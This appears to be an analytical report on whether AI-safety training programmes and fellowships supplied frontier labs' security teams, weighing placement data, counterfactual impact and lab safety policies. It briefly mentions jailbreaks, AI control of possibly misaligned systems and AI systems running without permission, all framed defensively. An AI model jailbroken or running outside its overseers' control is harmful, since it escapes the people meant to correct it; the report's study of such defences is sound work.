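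For the second AI Security Bootcamp, held in Singapore in April 2026, the organisers wanted security professionals with at least five years' experience and required no knowledge of AI. They cut the course to seven days, including one on protecting weights and verifying what models produce, and promised to teach participants how to position themselves for jobs at AI labs, among other employers. Five years is also the minimum in many of the labs' job advertisements, so these participants would have met it before the course began. The bootcamp could give them knowledge of AI and useful contacts, but they would already have been qualified as security engineers.

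Wrena Sproat and Caleb Parikh designed AI Security Forum's *Cybersecurity Bootcamp for AI Security*, a free course that lasts two to six weeks and requires no security background. Each day, participants learn about one weakness, such as weights that can be stolen from a chip's memory, and then build a defence against it, such as encryption. The organisers have published a syllabus but no dates, number of places or results.

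Heron, a field-building group that started with Open Philanthropy's support, focuses on experienced people. Its four-month remote fellowship takes 8 to 30 hours a week, so a participant could keep a job during it, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Heron AI Security Fellowship*. Fellows work in small teams on research projects and receive $1,000 to $2,000 for each stage they complete. Heron also gives career advice. In December 2025 it helped run a conference in Tel Aviv for about 200 people, with speakers from Meta, the chipmaker NVIDIA and safety organisations, according to the AI Security Forum.

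Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, proposed in *Ten AI safety projects I'd like people to work on* (2025) that someone run a programme for security engineers with at least a few years' experience, perhaps as a six-week, part-time discussion group. Abbey Chaver, who works at Coefficient Giving, said it also makes grants to individuals who want to move into the field but have no particular job or project in mind. She did not say how many security engineers it had funded or what they did afterwards.

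Research fellowships are larger and better funded. MATS, which began in the winter of 2021–22, now takes about 120 people at a time across all its subjects. For its January 2027 round, it offers $6,400 a month and up to $16,000 a month of computing power on technical tracks. Over 12 weeks, a technical fellow who uses the full allowance receives about $60,000 in support, not counting housing, meals and travel.

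In the table, a dash means that no figure appears to be public.

| Scheme | Dates | Places | Support for participants | Published job outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Bootcamp, London | 4–29 August 2025 | – | All expenses | – |
| AI Security Bootcamp, Singapore | 20–26 April 2026 | 10–12 | Course and accommodation | – |
| Cybersecurity Bootcamp for AI Security | – | – | Free course and meals, some help with travel and housing | – |
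| Heron fellowship | Applications closed 27 December 2025 | – | $1,000–$2,000 per stage | – |
| MATS, all subjects | Since winter 2021–22 | About 120 in a recent cohort | $6,400 a month, housing, meals and travel | 80% of pre-2025 alumni work on "AI safety/security" |
| Anthropic Fellows, all subjects | Since early 2025 | More than 200 so far | Stipend and about $15,000 a month of computing power | Over 35% of past fellows joined Anthropic to work on AI safety |

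### What the placement figures count

Neither of the two published outcomes separates security work from alignment work. MATS reports that more than 200 alumni work at organisations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute, RAND and several research charities. That total would include both an alignment researcher at a charity and a security engineer at OpenAI.

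MATS has a separate track for protecting the data centres, chips and weights that advanced AI depends on. According to MATS's *Systems security*, strong candidates in past cohorts came from security teams at technology companies, government security work, chip design and cryptography research, among other backgrounds. Some had therefore already worked for the kinds of employer in the claim. If a lab hired them straight from the fellowship, the last-employer rule would not count that earlier work. MATS has not published how many of the track's fellows joined a lab's security team.

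Anthropic's figure of over 35% covers fellows who stayed on to work full-time on AI safety. If it applied to all of the first 200 fellows, about 70 would have been hired. The fellowship includes security projects, but the examples concern misuse of models. In one, fellows built AI agents that found weaknesses worth $4.6 million in blockchain contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency). In another, a fellow developed a quick way to block new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Neither project protects Anthropic's own systems, so people hired to continue such work would not pass the duties test.

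An older survey shows more clearly how much the results could depend on who replies. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports that 72 alumni of the first four MATS programmes responded in 2024, 46% of those eligible, and that 78% of respondents described their work as alignment research or AI control (keeping AI systems safe even if they are misaligned). That is about 56 of roughly 157 eligible alumni. The share among all eligible alumni would be 36% if none of the others did such work and 90% if all of them did.

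Three alumni in the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* said they worked on AI capabilities, which means making models more powerful. Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. A count of alumni at labs can therefore include people who work in neither security nor safety.

### Security work outside the labs

Some of the community's security people never join a lab's staff. Chaver estimated that about 120 people had made significant contributions to what she called the AI infrastructure security shortlist, and that their work amounted to 40 to 60 full-time jobs. The shortlist has five problems:

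- keeping models from being stolen or tampered with
- controlling who can use a model's dangerous abilities
- verifying what other developers or countries do with their computing power
- getting useful work from AI systems that may not be trustworthy
- preventing, detecting and stopping AI systems that run without permission

She estimated that 30 to 40 people work on protecting weights and algorithms from theft, but only one to five on the problem of AI systems running without permission. These rough figures come from what she called a shallow investigation and probably miss unpublished work. Even so, 40 to 60 full-time jobs would already be well above the 25 that Zabel and Muehlhauser thought more likely than not by 2029. The two estimates aren't quite comparable, because the earlier one was of demand for security experts and also covered biosecurity.

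Chaver considered a security job at a frontier lab the most direct way to work on these problems. But lab teams must handle urgent threats, so she also wanted people elsewhere to develop defences that labs will need later. In her account, a policy research group defines a problem, a technical organisation builds a solution, and labs adopt it through a purchase, an industry standard or a law. She gives RAND's report on model weights as an example of the first step. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all draw on that report in their safety policies.

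Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's centre on AI and security, previously led flood-forecasting research at Google. His co-authors on the weights report included Dan Lahav, who runs the company Irregular, and Yogev Bar-On, who runs the start-up Attestable. Both companies aim to solve parts of the labs' security problem that the report described.

Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, tests what labs' models can do in a cyberattack. OpenAI cites its results in the safety documents for several models, and Anthropic uses its method for rating the difficulty of hacking tasks, according to Sequoia Capital, which has invested in the company. Irregular's other founder is Omer Nevo, its chief technology officer. The AI Security Forum's programme lists his current post but not his earlier career, so it doesn't show whether he came from industry, the armed forces or the safety community.

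The Security Level 5 (SL5) task force is named after the highest of RAND's security levels. According to MATS, it planned to build a prototype data centre with frontier labs in 2026 and took on MATS fellows to help. It has also advertised full-time jobs on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, including work attacking its own designs to find weaknesses. People in these jobs help protect labs but would not appear in a count of lab security staff.

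Ladish, a former CISO and consultant, moved in the other direction, founding Palisade Research after working on Anthropic's security. Kristian Rönn, who co-founded the AI hardware security company Lucid Computing, had a background more typical of the safety community. He worked on catastrophic risks at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and then started another company, Normative, according to MATS's *Stream overview*. One of the Singapore bootcamp's two leaders was a research engineer at Conjecture, an AI safety company. The other, Heron's head of cyber security, had spent more than six years researching malware and the security of robots and connected devices.

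These organisations compete with labs for the same people. Chaver thought the field most lacked mid-career security engineers from frontier labs, the largest cloud companies and national security. Hazell had heard that the shortage was worst outside labs because pay there was much lower. 80,000 Hours is more optimistic, reporting that even charities and small companies can match the salaries of other security jobs. It also notes that frontier labs "pay a lot", so an engineer with offers from a lab and a charity might still have to accept less to work at the charity.

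### How far the programmes' records can be trusted

Programmes choose what to count, and they have an interest in reporting good results because they need applicants and donors. A programme may leave a figure unpublished for reasons other than poor results. A course with 12 participants, for example, may not have surveyed them, or may not want to identify people who protect valuable secrets. But a programme with a dozen graduates in lab security teams would have good reason to publish the number.

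MATS is unusually frank about this problem. Its 2025 alumni survey received 123 responses, and successful, engaged alumni were more likely to reply, according to an analysis on a site about MATS selection. Asked how the fellowship had helped, 32 named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from a mentor. These are the alumni's own opinions, and a better CV or reference may help one person get a job that would otherwise have gone to an equally good candidate.

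Selection makes it even harder to tell what the fellowship achieved. About 2,200 people applied for MATS's summer 2026 cohort, and about 120 received offers. People this strong would often find good jobs without the programme. The Singapore bootcamp and Heron's fellowship also select experienced professionals, who could apply to a lab directly. To estimate its effect, a programme would have to compare its participants with applicants it narrowly rejected. None of the programmes in the table appears to have done this for security jobs.

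The follow-up period was also short: as of December 2026, it was less than eight months for the Singapore participants and about 15 months for the London participants. A London participant who started a first security job straight after the bootcamp would not have five years' experience until 2030, so a lack of lab placements so far would be weak evidence that the course had failed.

People who started training after the 2019 post have had much longer to gain experience. Someone who took a first security job in autumn 2019 would have had five years' experience by autumn 2024, when labs were expanding their security teams. They didn't need to enrol in a programme, so graduation records would not include them. But Zabel and Muehlhauser asked interested readers, including people already working in security, to fill in a form that 80,000 Hours managed. If 80,000 Hours still has the responses,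 it could ask those people where they work now.

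## How far staff backgrounds can measure the pipeline's contribution

Few of the labs' security staff have a visible tie to the safety community, but this doesn't show that the talent pipeline contributed little. Even a perfect list of every employee's background would give only the community's share of the staff. A funder needs to know the pipeline's counterfactual contribution, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the pipeline.

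### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A lab has a security team of 100 people. Five came from the safety community, which had 300 suitable people, and the other 95 came from industry, which had 300,000.

Only 5% of the team came from the community. But one in 60 of the community's suitable people got a job there, compared with about one in 3,160 from industry, so they were roughly 53 times as likely to be on the team. The same data could therefore be used to argue for keeping or cutting the pipeline's budget, depending on which figure is quoted.

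Neither figure measures contribution. The share depends on how many other people the lab hires. If the lab added 100 people from industry, the community's share would halve, even though the same five people were doing the same work. The rate of entry depends on who is in the pool. Most of the 300,000 people in industry never considered applying, whereas many community members trained because they wanted a job like this. If only 3,000 people from industry had applied, their success rate would have been about 3.2%, nearly double the community's 1.7%.

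Measuring the pipeline's contribution requires comparing each hire with the person the lab would otherwise have employed. Suppose everyone on the team does 100 units of useful work a year. The table compares the five community members with the people the lab would have hired instead, both when senior applicants are plentiful and when they are scarce.

| | Plentiful applicants | Scarce applicants |
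|---|---|---|
| Next-best candidates | Five people who would each do 95 units | Three people who would each do 70 units, and two jobs left empty |
| Work from the five community members | 500 | 500 |
| Work from the replacements | 475 | 210 |
| Difference in one year | 25 | 290 |
| Difference as a share of the team's 10,000 units | 0.25% | 2.9% |

The difference is almost 12 times as large when applicants are scarce, although the community's share of the team is 5% in both cases. The difference could be larger than 5% if one of the five persuaded the lab to adopt a control that later stopped a theft, and no replacement would have persuaded it. The difference would be negative if the five were worse than the applicants they beat.

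These figures measure what the five people contributed. The pipeline contributed less if some of them would have joined the lab without it. If three of the five would have joined anyway, and all five were equally hard to replace, the pipeline added 10 units in the first case and 116 in the second.

Real hires are harder to assess. *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives several reasons. The employer might not find anyone else at the same salary, the top candidate may be much better than the runner-up, and the runner-up is free to do useful work elsewhere. 80,000 Hours also apologises for having sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact is typically near zero because someone else would have taken the job. It recommends that candidates ask employers what they would do if they couldn't hire them. No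 lab appears to have published an answer for its security jobs.

In 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser, the pipeline's founders, argued that someone on a lab's security team could do a lot of good if they were better at the job, or understood the AI problem better, than the person who would otherwise have had it.

### Whether applicants were scarce

Holden Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he had never seen a hiring nightmare like Open Philanthropy's search for a security specialist. When he asked one professional to look out for candidates, the person laughed and said all the good people already had well-paid, exciting jobs. But a frontier lab has more to offer than a foundation. Karnofsky accepted that AI companies might one day be able to hire all the best people, though he didn't think that would happen soon.

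The labs recruited experienced security chiefs from other companies fairly soon. OpenAI hired Palantir's former CISO in 2024, and Hill reported the following year that Anthropic had appointed Netflix's. There is less evidence about engineers. *We need non-cybersecurity people*, written by someone who mentors effective altruists on IT careers, warns against an oversupply of cybersecurity professionals and says AI risk work also needs technology and infrastructure specialists. By contrast, in the comments on *Information security careers for GCR reduction*, a co-author thought that demand might exceed supply for decades even if many suitable people chose this career.

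Suitable candidates probably became less scarce as the labs became richer and better known. The same engineer could have been very hard to replace at Anthropic in 2021 and fairly easy to replace in 2025, but a staff count would give both hires equal weight.

### Supplying skilled staff

The community could have affected the labs' security by training staff, persuading skilled people to move, doing early work before a lab could attract senior hires, and increasing the labs' demand for security. Staff backgrounds are most informative about training, but even there they can mislead. The 2019 advice was to train at a company like Google or an agency like the NSA, so people who followed it may look like any other hire from those employers.

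Good evidence for this route would be that a course's graduates got lab security jobs more often than the applicants it narrowly rejected. It would also help if a hiring manager said that a job had been empty for months before a graduate took it. Evidence against the route would be that labs regularly preferred other applicants to graduates, or that the graduates who were hired had been fully qualified before the course.

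None of this evidence is public. The most promising individual story is of a reader who applied for Google's security rotation because of the 2019 post. Someone later asked what happened to that reader, apparently without getting a reply.

### Persuading skilled people to move

A commenter on *Information security careers for GCR reduction* who had once tried to hire a security officer thought it might be worth persuading people already well into security careers to worry about catastrophic risks. The commenter suspected that training was less likely to make someone good at security than at machine learning. But many security people the commenter knew thought effective altruists were wrong about catastrophic risks, even though they worried that surveillance could produce a lasting totalitarian state.

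The case for this route would be strong if senior recruits said the community's arguments had changed their minds, especially if they had turned down better offers. It would look weak if most had never encountered those arguments, or had moved for the pay or the technical problems. Clinton has not publicly explained his move, and the newsletter writer who joined OpenAI credited a recruiter.

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, writes in *Career Update* that he spent well over twenty hours talking to Anthropic's staff, from co-founders to junior researchers, and found that they shared his interest in making the whole field safer. He also thought they shared his views on publishing security research.

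Carlini studies attacks on AI systems and doesn't protect Anthropic's own, so he isn't security staff under the duties test. He also credits his move to Anthropic's employees, not to a course or a careers adviser. But his account illustrates how a lab's concern about safety can attract someone whom both employer-based rules would classify under industry. If community members helped create that culture, they contributed to his move without training him.

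### Doing the early work

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and set up the lab in December 2020, according to 80,000 Hours. Its first CISO arrived 28 months later. Ladish and DasSarma, who both had ties to the community, each worked on Anthropic's security during part of that period.

Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that a company can't hire a great team overnight and immediately have great security, because the right culture and practices take years to build. A modest improvement in 2021 could therefore have been worth more than the same improvement in 2025, when a large team was already in place.

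The case for this route would be stronger if Clinton kept much of what he inherited and if Anthropic had earlier tried and failed to hire experienced people. If he replaced nearly all of it, or if an ordinary consultancy could have done the same work, the community's contribution would be small. No public account describes what Clinton found when he arrived.

OpenAI's first security hire, Knight, has no known tie to the community, which suggests that a small lab could recruit security staff without it. But one hire doesn't prove that Anthropic, a newer lab, could have found someone similar when it needed to.

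A list of current staff is almost useless for assessing early work. Ladish, for example, would not appear on a list of Anthropic's security staff in 2026.

### Raising the demand for security

The best documentary evidence of the community's influence comes from the labs' safety policies. According to 80,000 Hours, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, advocated what are now called responsible scaling policies. Under such a policy, a company decides in advance which capabilities would be dangerous and what protection it must have before a model reaches them. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director, Chris Painter, presents these policies as a way to make security keep pace with what models can do.

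Anthropic published its first such policy in September 2023. In May 2024, it said the policy had given it a framework for discussing headcount and project timelines, and that the policy's security targets had helped its security team set priorities. Its ongoing preparations for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards for more capable models, had required "a surge of effort" in security.

Nick Joseph, an Anthropic co-founder, told 80,000 Hours that a policy like this could affect spending. If the company can't sell a model until it has the required safeguards, he said, the teams building them face the same pressure as the product teams. Clinton's biography on the Databricks site also says he promotes the security department's work to uphold the policy.

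Anthropic (2026) wrote that its policy had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, both after Anthropic's policy, but either company might have published one anyway.

These documents make it plausible that community-backed ideas increased demand for security staff, but there are three reasons for caution. First, Anthropic was already recruiting security engineers in March 2022, and Clinton joined five months before the first policy came out, so the policy may have influenced later hiring but can't explain why Anthropic began hiring security staff.

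Second, the ASL-3 security standard was meant to stop thieves without state backing. Any company with a product worth hundreds of millions of dollars would want that much protection. Anthropic left defence against states, the community's more distinctive concern, for later levels, and has since weakened its promises about those levels. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, RAND's security level 4 is a recommendation for the whole industry in the 2026 version of the policy. Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't meet the required standard, though it kept its existing protections. It argued that some of its old commitments only made sense if its competitors matched them.

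Third, Anthropic benefits from saying that its policy worked. Internal budget papers that cited the policy to justify new security jobs would be much better evidence than its own account. Security hiring that followed revenue, and didn't change as models approached the policy's thresholds, would count against this route.

RAND's report on model weights is another possible influence, although whether it counts as the community's work is debatable. RAND lists five of the six authors as affiliated with RAND and the sixth with Pattern Labs, now Irregular. Research like this can also lead a lab to promise less. When Anthropic explained why it restructured its policy, it quoted RAND's judgement that level 5 security is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

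More demand for security doesn't necessarily mean more jobs. Anthropic made security one of the main areas of its 2026 safety roadmap, and one goal is to attack its own systems in a way that finds more vulnerabilities than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty do. The company expects much of that work to be automated.

### Rival explanations for the labs' hiring

The simplest alternative explanation for the labs' security hiring is that their models are commercially valuable. In May 2024, Anthropic predicted that the share of its staff working on security would grow as its models became "more economically valuable to attackers". A company with no interest in catastrophic risk would have the same reason to hire security staff.

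Customers also want assurances, and the staff who protect Anthropic's systems have to make those assurances true. Anthropic's advertisement for a customer-facing CISO listed duties that included supporting important sales and passing on customers' and regulators' requirements.

Fear of espionage seems to have been important at OpenAI. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* describes fingerprint scanners, offline computers for sensitive projects, and "information tenting", which let employees discuss a project only if they had formal access to it. The crackdown reportedly intensified after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI said it was not responding to any particular breach.

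City AM also mentions the appointments of Stuckey and Nakasone as part of OpenAI's security expansion. Both men joined in 2024, so DeepSeek's January 2025 release can't have prompted their appointments, but a more general fear of spies could have.

Government pressure is harder to separate from the community's influence. Anthropic says that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, and that voluntary policies like its own helped shape these rules. If so, some government pressure began with ideas the community had promoted. The labs' classified contracts are more clearly separate from the community's influence, and they explain the advertisements for staff with security clearances.

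The mix of jobs gives only limited evidence of why a lab hired its security staff. Customers' requirements should produce more compliance jobs, and fear of espionage should produce more insider-risk jobs, but a lab that took catastrophic risk seriously would also hire for both. Comparing labs doesn't settle the question either, because OpenAI already had its own safety framework when it introduced its strict controls.

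The labs would almost certainly have built large security departments without the community. The community's policies probably made Anthropic do some of this work sooner, though how much sooner is unknown. They probably also gave Anthropic's security team a stronger argument when new controls inconvenienced researchers.

### Whether the labs could simply buy expertise

Sceptics of the pipeline argue that labs could always hire experts once they were willing to pay, so training newcomers added little. The security chiefs' careers fit this view, as do the many job advertisements in which labs ask for at least five years' experience.

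This is a strong argument against training beginners for jobs at today's large labs. It is weaker for small labs that can't yet attract senior people, and it doesn't explain why a lab decides to pay. If the community's policies influenced that decision, the hiring of an experienced engineer from Google could be partly a result of the community's work.

Supporters of the pipeline reply that staff who understand catastrophic risk set different priorities. Zabel and Muehlhauser expected them to concentrate more on state attackers and on problems specific to very advanced AI. In the discussion below *Information security careers for GCR reduction*, one of the two said that experienced professionals they had met didn't readily adapt to the threats that worried the foundation. A footnote in the post adds that security may make a lab's leaders more willing to spend time on safety checks, if it makes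 them confident that nobody will steal the model in the meantime.

An economic argument also supports their view. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, told 80,000 Hours that companies often leave good protections unused because someone else suffers the losses. He gave the example of credit card companies, which had to absorb fraud losses after a US law limited a cardholder's liability to $50. They then introduced measures such as holograms and real-time checks. A lab loses money if someone steals its model, but it would bear only part of the harm if the thief used the model to hurt a great many people. Commercial incentives alone would therefore probably lead labs to spend too little on security, and an employee who cared about the wider harm might push for more.

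Staff who push for more security may not get it, because executives decide how much inconvenience to accept. Joseph told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic would always balance security against productivity and would not aim for zero risk. Concern about state attackers also exists outside the community, as Clinton's work at Google illustrates.

No public account describes a community member in a lab's security department making a decision that an equally skilled professional from outside the community would have made differently. Such cases could easily exist, because labs rarely publish their internal disagreements about security, but for now the supporters' argument is a plausible but untested prediction.

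### Whether 2019 was too recent

Supporters also argue that a pipeline begun in 2019 could not yet have produced security chiefs. The chiefs' careers mostly support this. Before joining their labs, Clinton had about 11 years' experience in security, Stuckey more than ten at Palantir, and Gudanets more than 16 at Google and Netflix. Flynn had started managing security operations 19 years before he joined his.

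Someone who took a first security job in June 2019, when Zabel and Muehlhauser published their appeal, would have had less than six and a half years' experience when Anthropic appointed Gudanets. That person won't reach ten years until mid-2029.

Knight may be an exception, because he is not known to have run a company's security before and it is unclear how long his earlier career was. Someone who started in 2019 could by now be qualified for a similar job at a new lab. Stuckey became Palantir's CISO within five years of joining, though he may have had earlier experience.

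The argument doesn't hold for people who already worked in security, whom Zabel and Muehlhauser also wanted to reach. Someone with five years' experience in 2019 would have had ten by 2024, when both OpenAI and Google DeepMind appointed new chiefs. If the pipeline had attracted many people with that much experience, one or two might have been serious candidates.

A five-year experience requirement doesn't explain an absence of engineers either, since someone who started in 2019 could have met it by 2024. But much of the pipeline is newer than 2019. 80,000 Hours published *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths* in April 2023, and the AI security bootcamps began in 2025. A beginner who followed the 80,000 Hours advice as soon as it appeared would reach five years' experience in 2028 at the earliest.

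The labs have also had very few security chiefs. Suppose 5% of the qualified candidates for each of the five jobs had come through the pipeline, and each lab chose at random from all its qualified candidates. The chance that none of the five chiefs would be a pipeline graduate is 0.95^5, or about 77%. If the pipeline had supplied 20% of the candidates, the chance would still be about 33%. The 5% and 20% figures are invented, but a mature and fairly successful pipeline could easily have produced no chiefs. A survey of the labs' engineers with five to eight years' experience would be a better test, and a lab could run one now.
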